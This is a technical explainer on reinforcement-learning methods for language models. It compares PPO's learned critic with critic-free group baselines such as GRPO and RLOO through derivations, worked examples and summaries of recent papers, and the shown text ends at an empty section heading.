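# Training language models with and without a learned critic: what is lost and gained

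## How PPO, group-relative and leave-one-out methods turn a reward into an update

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of most large language models, after they have learned to continue text and imitate good answers. The model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and an algorithm uses these scores, called rewards, to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to score answers. An automatic check might test whether the final number in a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether a program passes its tests, and its score is called a verifiable reward.

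The reward is a single number that arrives only at the very end. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word, and a worked solution can contain thousands of them. If the final answer is wrong, some of those tokens caused the failure and many had little to do with it, but the reward doesn't identify which. This makes it hard to decide how much each token's probability should change.

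For several years the usual method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well a partly written answer will turn out. From 2024 many developers dropped the critic and instead compared several answers to the same prompt, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that critic-free methods dominate current practice, though some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. PPO, GRPO and RLOO all use the same basic update and differ mainly in the number that multiplies it.

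### The update they share

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on robots and game players. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one complete answer or attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. As Yang and colleagues note, appending a token leads to the next state with certainty, so in plain text generation all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last.

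Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the answer, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $R$ for the final reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Computing the gradient of $J$ directly would mean summing over every answer the model could possibly write. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round this. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the sum into an average over answers sampled from the policy, and the log-probability of an answer splits into one term per token. The result is the policy gradient:

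$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The 1992 algorithm REINFORCE estimates this expectation from sampled rollouts. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. $(R - b)$ scales the step in that direction and reverses it when negative.

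The baseline $b$ is a reference value subtracted from the reward to make the update less noisy. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 7, 8 and 9. With $b = 0$, the update pushes all three up, including the worst, and which answer gains most depends heavily on which ones the policy happened to sample. With $b = 8$, the update pushes the worst down and the best up, and leaves the middle one alone. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token choice being evaluated.

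The natural baseline is the reward the policy can expect from where it stands. Two definitions make that exact. The value $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the average final reward when the policy continues from state $s_t$. The action value $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ is the average when the policy writes $y_t$ next and then continues. The advantage is their difference:

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

When text receives a single reward at the end, the advantage of a token $y_t$ is $V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$, the change in expected reward that the token brings. This is because $s_t$ and $y_t$ together determine $s_{t+1}$. If the policy would solve a problem 40% of the time from some point, and 70% of the time once it has written "factorise", then "factorise" has an advantage of 0.3. The advantages of all the tokens in an answer add up to the reward it received minus the reward expected at the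 start.

The value function $V^\pi$ is unknown, and measuring it by sampling many continuations from every token would take an enormous amount of compute. PPO trains a network to predict it at every token. GRPO and RLOO estimate it only at the prompt.

### What a critic does

A critic, or learned value function, is a network trained to predict the expected final reward from a partly finished rollout. It is usually a copy of the language model that outputs one number per token instead of next-token probabilities (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *LE CRITIQUE*).

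When the critic serves as a baseline, we subtract its value estimate from the observed reward, so token $t$ gets $R - V(s_t)$. The estimate changes along the answer, so a token written when success already looked certain gets little credit for it.

Bootstrapping replaces the observed reward in the advantage with the critic's later predictions. The estimate for token $t$ becomes $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the formula for the true advantage with the critic's estimates in place of the true values. If these estimates are accurate, bootstrapping can identify a single bad step in an answer that ended well. A poor critic can push the policy in a wrong direction when used this way, rather than just adding noise as it does when used only as a baseline.

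PPO normally mixes the two, using a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed for simulated walking robots. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the one-step prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and the value after the last token is zero. It then adds up the errors from step $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

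$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Language-model training almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which relies entirely on the critic's next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$, which involves no bootstrapping. Programs compute the sum backwards from the end of the answer, using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

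A four-token example shows how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 just before each token, and the answer is correct and earns a reward of 1. The one-step errors are then 0.1, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.4.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
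| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.78 | +0.40 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

Token 2 looks like a mistake, because predicted success fell from 0.5 to 0.2 after it, and token 3 made up for the drop. With $\lambda = 0$, the update makes token 2 less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the update makes it more likely because the answer was correct. When rewards are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between them, $\lambda = 1$ can never give a negative advantage to any token of a correct answer. The critic then changes only how strongly the update reinforces each of those tokens.

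### One round of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. With language models, a round of PPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The program stores the probability it gave each token, and this snapshot of the policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. The reward model or the automatic check scores each finished answer. In training on human preferences each token usually also carries a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.
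3. The critic reads each answer and predicts the final reward at every token.
4. GAE combines the rewards and the predictions into one advantage per token.
5. The optimiser takes a few gradient steps on the policy, commonly one to four according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the clipped objective below.
6. The optimiser refits the critic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the usual recipe, regression on mean-squared error: the critic's predictions move towards the returns that followed. Then the policy writes a fresh batch.

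Step 5 needs some care because the answers go stale. After the first gradient step, the policy under training is no longer quite the policy that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and limits how far that ratio can profitably move:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

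If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the policy sampled a token with probability 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 when the token's advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.08 when it is negative. Updates for other tokens may also lower the probability of a token with a positive advantage, say to 0.07. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, so the update can still raise that probability. On the first gradient step every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

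On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping seems to matter less for language models, which start with a much better policy than a randomly initialised robot controller. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in its preference-training runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

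Clipping and the critic are separate parts of PPO. GRPO keeps clipping but drops the critic. RLOO, as Ahmadian and colleagues described it, drops both and also treats the whole answer as one action. Because PPO and RLOO differ in several ways, a difference in their performance is only limited evidence about the critic's effect.

### Comparing answers with each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and gave two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

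GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and measures each answer against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this advantage. The rest of the objective, including the clipping, matches PPO's, except that the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward.

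Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removes the division by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Dr. GRPO also replaces GRPO's division by answer length, which does not appear in the advantage formula, with division by a constant. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each token of a long answer counts for less. This favours short answers among correct ones and reduces the penalty on long answers among wrong ones. The same work found division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, so the length effect does not result from dropping the critic.

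RLOO leaves each answer out of its own baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to language models from earlier work by Kool and colleagues:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

In all three formulas, the group average estimates $V^\pi(x)$, the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$ before it generates any tokens. The formulas contain no value estimate for later points in the answer, so the advantage cannot vary from token to token and there is no later estimate to bootstrap from.

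Two other methods use different baselines. ReMax (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the reward of the greedy answer, which the policy produces by always picking the most probable next token. REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average over the whole batch, across all prompts, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A variant for harder reasoning tasks subtracts the group mean first.

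### Eight answers, three correct

Suppose a model samples eight answers to one prompt, and three are correct with reward 1 and five are wrong with reward 0. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. In RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other seven answers, which is 2/7 for a correct answer and 3/7 for a wrong one.

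| Method | Each of the 3 correct answers | Each of the 5 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | +0.714 | −0.429 |

(Code that computes the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in the denominator gives GRPO values of +1.21 and −0.72.)

The RLOO numbers are exactly 8/7 of the Dr. GRPO numbers. Lambert shows that the factor is always $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. If the group size is fixed, the factor is constant and a slightly different learning rate compensates for it, so the two advantages are equivalent in practice.

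GRPO's factor changes from prompt to prompt. In this example, it multiplies the Dr. GRPO values by about 2.07. If only one of the eight answers were correct, Dr. GRPO would give +0.875 and −0.125, and GRPO would give +2.65 and −0.38, a factor of about 3.02. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on prompts where nearly all the answers are wrong or nearly all are right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias to remove. Lambert is less sure, because a hard problem with a single success may be especially worth learning from.

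Another problem arises when all the scores in a group are close together. Dividing by their small standard deviation stretches trivial differences between a reward model's scores to the size of large ones. Hu and colleagues say that the advantage explodes as the standard deviation approaches zero, but this overstates the effect, because no member of a group of $G$ can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the group's mean, which is 2.65 for eight answers.

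If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage in the table becomes zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. With a critic, the advantages can still be nonzero. If the critic had predicted 0.8 for a prompt and all eight answers then failed, the first token of each would receive an advantage of −0.8 at $\lambda = 1$.

ReMax and REINFORCE++ would treat the original eight answers differently again. ReMax gives correct samples 0 and wrong ones −1 if the greedy answer is correct, but gives correct samples +1 and wrong ones 0 if the greedy answer is wrong. In a batch with an average reward of 0.6, basic REINFORCE++ gives correct answers +0.4 and wrong ones −0.6 before scaling, however hard this prompt is.

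### Networks in memory

According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO can require up to four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In the standard set-up described in *Efficient RLHF* (2023), the policy and the reference model both start as copies of the supervised fine-tuned model, and the critic starts as a copy of the reward model.

Removing the critic reduces the number of models from four to three. Verifiable rewards also remove the reward model, because a short program checks the outputs instead. Many developers who train on verifiable rewards also drop the KL penalty, so they no longer need the reference model.

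| Set-up | PPO | GRPO or RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, KL penalty | 4 | 3 |
| Verifiable reward, KL penalty | 3 | 2 |
| Verifiable reward, no KL penalty | 2 | 1 |

The policy and the critic are trained, so each needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's running statistics as well as for its parameters. The reference and reward models stay frozen and need neither. This is why *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, can estimate that GRPO saves close to half the run's memory. The estimate best fits the bottom row of the table, where two trained networks become one.

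The number of networks PPO needs can also vary. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained a reward model whose scores on partial answers are coherent enough to serve as value predictions, then used one frozen network for both roles. Peak GPU memory fell by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with comparable reward-model scores on validation prompts. This setup still uses a learned value function, but there is no separate critic to store or refit.

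Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs neither a critic nor sampled rewards.

GRPO and RLOO replace the critic with extra rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to every question. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that RLOO's better baseline requires more sampling time, whereas *What Broke & Why* counts the extra attempts as ones developers "were doing anyway". Whether they are an added burden depends on how else the compute could be used. A budget of 1,024 rollouts covers 16 prompts in groups of 64, 128 prompts in groups of eight, or 1,024 prompts with a critic, which needs only one rollout per prompt. Critic-free training doesn't require large groups, since ReMax needs two answers per prompt and REINFORCE++ can run on one, but both then lose the averaging over several answers that makes the group baseline a good estimate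 of the prompt's difficulty.

Groups also add waiting time because, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, no answer's advantage can be computed until the slowest answer in its group finishes. In systems that generate answers and update the policy in parallel, the policy keeps changing during the wait. The finished answers become off-policy data, generated by an older version of the policy than the one they will update. The delay grows with the length of the slowest answer.

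## What the mathematics says about bias, variance and credit

An update computed from a few sampled rollouts can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true gradient of expected reward and the average update over all the rollouts the policy might have produced. Variance measures how widely individual updates scatter around that average. Sampling more rollouts reduces the variance but does not remove the bias.

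### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Take a partly written answer $s_t$ and any number $b$ that does not depend on which token comes next. The baseline contributes this much to the expected gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = b\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

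The next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so even a wildly wrong baseline does not bias the gradient estimate. For example, subtracting 100 from rewards between 0 and 1 would make individual updates useless, but their average would still be the true gradient.

Venkatraman and colleagues give a sufficient condition for using extra information in a baseline, which is that the information is independent of the current token given the text so far. Other answers to the same prompt meet this condition. So does a stored reference answer, which is why a critic may use one that the policy is not given. The current answer's later tokens and reward do not meet it. RLOO therefore satisfies the condition, as does a badly trained critic used only as a baseline.

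GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, which makes up $1/G$ of the mean. GRPO's advantage is therefore the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Before any division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update points in the right direction but is one eighth too small in groups of eight, as in the earlier example.

The group baseline also has a sampling error. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and rewards are 0 or 1, a single reward has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of the other $G-1$ rewards has variance $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. At $p = 0.5$, the baseline is typically off by 0.19 in groups of eight and by 0.13 in groups of 16. This error adds to the variance of the answer's own reward, so the advantage has a variance of 0.286 with eight answers and 0.267 with 16. A baseline equal to $p$ would reduce it to 0.25. In groups of eight, a perfect critic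 that used only the prompt could therefore remove at most an eighth of the advantage's variance. To remove more, the critic would also have to use the partial answer.

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned critic makes advantages noisier than a constant baseline would once the variance of the critic's errors exceeds the variance of the true values it estimates. At that point, explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, falls to zero.

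### Dividing by the standard deviation and by length

Suppose a method gives every correct answer to a prompt the advantage $c_+$ and every wrong one $-c_-$. The log-derivative identity behind the policy gradient turns the average update for the prompt into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = c_+\nabla_\theta p - c_-\nabla_\theta(1-p) = (c_+ + c_-)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

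For any positive $c_+$ and $c_-$, the average update points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. When rewards are 0 or 1, a rule that uses only a group's rewards can therefore change the prompt's weight and the noise in its update, but not the update's average direction.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is such a rule. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the group is correct, a correct answer receives $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$ (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SPPO*). At $\hat{p} = 0.1$ these are +3 and −0.33. Their sizes add up to $1/\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, so in very large groups a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time gets 1.67 times the weight of one it solves half the time. In groups of eight the ratio is only about 1.25.

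Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, conclude that GRPO favours prompts of medium difficulty, which seems to contradict the result above. They add up the absolute advantages in a group and get $2G\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, which is largest when half the answers are correct. Both results are correct, because medium prompts have the larger sum with or without division by the standard deviation, but the division narrows their lead. In a group of eight, the sum is 8 with four correct answers and 5.3 with one. Without the division, the sums would be 4 and 1.75.

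With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, proves that every group with any spread in its rewards has the same total squared advantage, $G-1$. If seven answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth receives +2.47 and the others −0.35 (with $G-1$ in the denominator of the standard deviation), as if the eighth were the only correct answer. When the difference is no larger than the noise in the reward, chance determines which answer receives the large advantage.

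Division by answer length does change the direction, because length depends on the tokens the policy chose. Treat $b$ as fixed and write $T$ for the length. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\right]$$

so training raises a different quantity from the expected reward. With $b = 0.5$, a correct answer counts for +0.005 if it has 100 tokens and +0.0005 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer counts for −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, the only way to raise this quantity is to fail at greater length.

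### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing, and the probability of drawing one is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, point out that the share of uniform groups grows during training, as the policy learns to solve more prompts on every attempt. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards the uniform groups, but it has to generate them first. In their tests, DAPO spent 192 seconds per step on rollouts, against 104 for GRPO. Their method trains a small text classifier to predict the policy's average reward on each prompt, and skips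 prompts with predictions below 0.2 or above 0.8. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 39.4% across five mathematics benchmarks, against 37.9% for GRPO with the same compute and 39.8% for DAPO with 1.7 times as much. The classifier is in effect a small value function for prompts, though it selects training data instead of supplying a baseline.

The wasted compute is considerable, but the lost signal is smaller than the table suggests. At $p = 0.1$, a baseline that knew $p$ would give each answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.1. These groups make up 43% of all groups but would supply about 5% of the expected gradient, because nearly all the signal on hard prompts comes from the rare successes.

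### Are group advantages biased against hard prompts?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that group methods underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones. Its theorem covers only groups with mixed rewards, and the paper states that the average error over all groups is zero, so the result does not contradict the proof above.

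The case of $p = 0.1$ and eight answers shows where the effect comes from. A mixed group contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125, already above the true success rate. The mean across mixed groups is 0.176 on average, so their advantages are too low by an average of 0.076. In all-wrong groups the mean is 0, so the advantages are too high by 0.1. Mixed groups occur 57% of the time and all-wrong groups 43%, so the two errors cancel on average.

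Yang and colleagues also calculate that a correct answer to such a prompt receives an average advantage of 0.79 in mixed groups, when it should receive 0.9. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the factor $(G-1)/G$, which shrinks the update equally for every prompt. Wrong answers in the same groups receive −0.17 instead of −0.1. Together, these effects make the average update from a mixed group 1.54 times the true gradient for this hard prompt. Discarding uniform groups and drawing fresh prompts does not change the balance between prompts either, because a hard prompt's groups are kept less often but each one kept has a proportionately larger update.

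Dividing by the standard deviation limits how large an advantage can be. A correct answer to a prompt with a 5% success rate should have an advantage of $\sqrt{0.95/0.05} = 4.36$, but the limit for groups of eight is 2.65.

Yang and colleagues' remedy gives hard prompts more weight and easy prompts less, and it raised scores on five mathematics benchmarks. This doesn't show that it corrected a bias, since the new weighting may train better for other reasons. Yu and colleagues tested fixed weightings and found that favouring hard prompts gave the best results on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, while favouring easy prompts was slightly better on two easier benchmarks.

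### The critic's two uses in a two-step task

Suppose a task has two steps. The policy takes a good first step half the time. It then succeeds with probability 0.9 after a good first step and 0.1 after a bad one, so the overall success rate is 0.5. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 at the start and either 0.9 or 0.1 after the first step. The table compares this critic with a group large enough for its mean to be exactly 0.5.

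| First step, outcome | Probability | Step 1: group mean | Step 1: critic, λ = 1 | Step 1: critic, λ = 0 | Step 2: group mean | Step 2: critic, either λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, success | 45% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Good, failure | 5% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Bad, success | 5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Bad, failure | 45% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

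At the first step, a perfect critic with λ = 1 gives the same advantages as the group mean. Both penalise a good first step one time in ten, when the second step goes wrong. Only bootstrapping, at λ = 0, gives the good first step an advantage of +0.4 every time.

At the second step, the critic helps as a baseline. The first step has already settled much of the outcome, so the reward's remaining variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, down from 0.25. Advantages computed with the critic have this smaller variance, while those computed with the group mean still have a variance of 0.25. How much a λ = 1 critic can help therefore depends on how early the outcome becomes predictable. If the chance of success stayed at 50% until the last token, a perfect critic would do no better than the group mean.

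All three methods are right on average, but they differ in how many rollouts they need. Over many rollouts, the group mean also gives the good first step an advantage of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. An effect that large shows up after a handful of rollouts, but most steps in a long answer have much smaller effects. If a step raised the chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.52, its advantage would be 0.02, while the noise in each rollout would be about 0.5. It would take around 625 rollouts through that step to shrink the standard error to the size of the effect.

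### What a wrong critic does

Now suppose the critic gets the two situations backwards, predicting 0.3 after a good first step and 0.7 after a bad one. With λ = 1, the second step's advantages become noisier but the average update stays correct. With λ = 0, the good first step receives an advantage of $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ in every rollout. Training therefore makes that step less likely, and using more rollouts makes the update more consistent without correcting its direction.

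For values in between, the good step's average advantage is

$$0.9\lambda + 0.3(1-\lambda) - 0.5 = 0.6\lambda - 0.2$$

which has the right sign only when λ is above one third. In a two-step task the bias is always $(1-\lambda)$ times the critic's error about the situation after the step. An error of the same size after every possible step does no harm, because it then acts like a baseline. The damage comes from misjudging one option relative to another.

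In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) found that the baseline term integrates to zero, whereas replacing the true value function with an estimate adds an error term that need not vanish.

Over long answers, even a λ close to 1 means heavy reliance on the critic. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single final reward, GAE for token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens can be rewritten as

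$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

At λ = 0.95, the weight on the real reward halves about every 13.5 tokens back from the end of the answer. It is 0.6% one hundred tokens before the end and about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ for the first token of a 1,000-token answer. The rest of the weight is on an average of the critic's predictions, mostly over the next few dozen tokens. With a perfect critic this does no harm, because its predictions match the reward on average. With an imperfect critic, the updates for early tokens reflect its errors and depend very little on whether the answer was right. Raising λ to 0.999 keeps 37% of the weight on the reward for the first of those 1,000 tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low λ in language-model training for this reason, and set it to 1 in their own experiments.

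### The best baseline is not always the expected reward

A perfect critic used as a baseline need not minimise variance. The scatter of an update depends on the size of the gradient as well as the size of the advantage, so the baseline should fit best where gradients are largest. For a single choice with $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the baseline with the least variance is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\lVert g\rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g\rVert^2\right]}$$

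Greensmith and colleagues derived the general form of the variance-minimizing baseline and showed that any other baseline adds variance in proportion to its weighted squared distance from the optimum.

The effect can be large. Suppose a policy picks the right one of two tokens 90% of the time, and its only parameter is the difference between the tokens' scores. Then $g$ is 0.1 for the right token and −0.9 for the wrong one, and the true gradient is 0.09.

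| Baseline | Update after the right token | Update after the wrong token | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 (true expected reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 (optimal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The perfect critic produces 64 times as much variance as using no baseline, because it leaves a large advantage on the rare token whose gradient is also large.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, extend the idea to long answers. They show that the true value function is the optimal baseline only if gradients at different tokens are uncorrelated and the size of the gradient does not depend on which token the policy picks. They think neither condition holds for language models. Their baseline at position $t$ averages the group's rewards, weighting each answer by its accumulated squared gradient up to that position.

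The exact solution takes too much computation, so the method's "optimal" solution relies on several approximations. Li and colleagues assume that gradients at different positions point in similar directions and that the answers in a group will accumulate similar amounts of gradient in future. They also estimate each token's squared gradient from the output probabilities alone, which gives nearly zero for a token the policy was sure of. In practice, each answer also contributes to its own baseline. In GRPO this only rescales the update, but here the shrinkage depends on the answer's weight, so it can also change the update's direction. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible because it falls as $1/G$, but that argument is weaker for groups of four.

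The method nevertheless did well in trials. On an eight-billion-parameter model, its best AIME 2025 score during training was 30.3%, against 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. Groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens. The gradient norm stayed steady in runs where the other methods eventually collapsed.

This is evidence that reducing variance helps, but not that better credit assignment does. The baseline depends only on the position in the answer, not on the text before it. In the two-step task, its value at the second step would be the same whether the first step had been good or bad.

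### One choice or thousands

Another defence of critic-free training holds that there is no credit to divide among the parts of an answer. Ahmadian and colleagues treated a whole answer as one action, and Wang and colleagues later developed the argument for long mathematical reasoning. In this setup, called a contextual bandit, the prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the action, and the reward scores it. On this view, the only value worth estimating is the chance of solving the prompt.

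This is correct about bias. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the one-step and token-by-token descriptions have the same expected gradient. But a prompt-level baseline can leave more variance than a critic does. In the two-step task, it leaves a variance of 0.25 at the second step, while a perfect critic leaves 0.09. Wang and colleagues correctly say that the variance of their single advantage does not depend on the length of the answer. But the update multiplies that advantage by a sum of gradients, one for each token, and Li and colleagues point out that the variance of this sum grows with length.

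Token-level critics may be too inaccurate to deliver their theoretical benefit, which is the practical argument for the one-step view. SPPO trains a critic that takes only the prompt as input, and it needs one rollout per prompt. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.1% across five benchmarks, against 47.1% for GRPO with groups of eight and 44.1% for PPO. Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's weakness partly to the bias of GAE over long answers. But they ran PPO with λ = 1, which involves no bootstrapping, so noise from a poor baseline would fit their set-up better.

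Another objection is that the critic's advantages vanish near the end of correct answers. An accurate critic should produce this pattern, because tokens written after success is certain cannot change the outcome. It is a fault only if the critic's value estimate rises too late, so that credit goes to the tokens that confirm a solution instead of those that led to it.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue instead that critic-free updates already contain information about value. They start from an idealised model in which every step, including the choice of token, can be differentiated. In that model, backpropagating through a rollout gives, on average, the value gradient, which is how the expected reward would change if the network's internal state at a given point changed slightly. Real token choices are discrete, so gradients can't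 pass through them. But in a transformer, some of the gradient still flows back through attention, because the internal states at later tokens are computed from those at earlier ones. They bound the missing part of the gradient by a constant times $\sqrt{H/\log|\mathcal{V}|}$, where $H$ is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the next-token choice and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

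The resemblance is too loose to support the conclusion. GRPO backpropagates the gradient of the sampled text's log-probability, multiplied by one advantage for the whole answer. This gradient indicates how to make the text more or less likely, but not which part of it earned the reward. If a good first step is followed by a bad second step and the answer fails, the update pushes down the probability of both. The bound is also tightest where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one next token, whereas credit matters most where there is a real choice between continuations.

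Asadulaev and colleagues took checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model and trained each to copy one of four labels, using the probability of the right label as the reward. The gains their formula predicted for the checkpoints had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the measured gains. Each answer was a single label, so the experiment could not test credit over many steps, and they describe the set-up as partly toy-like.

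### From one update to a whole run

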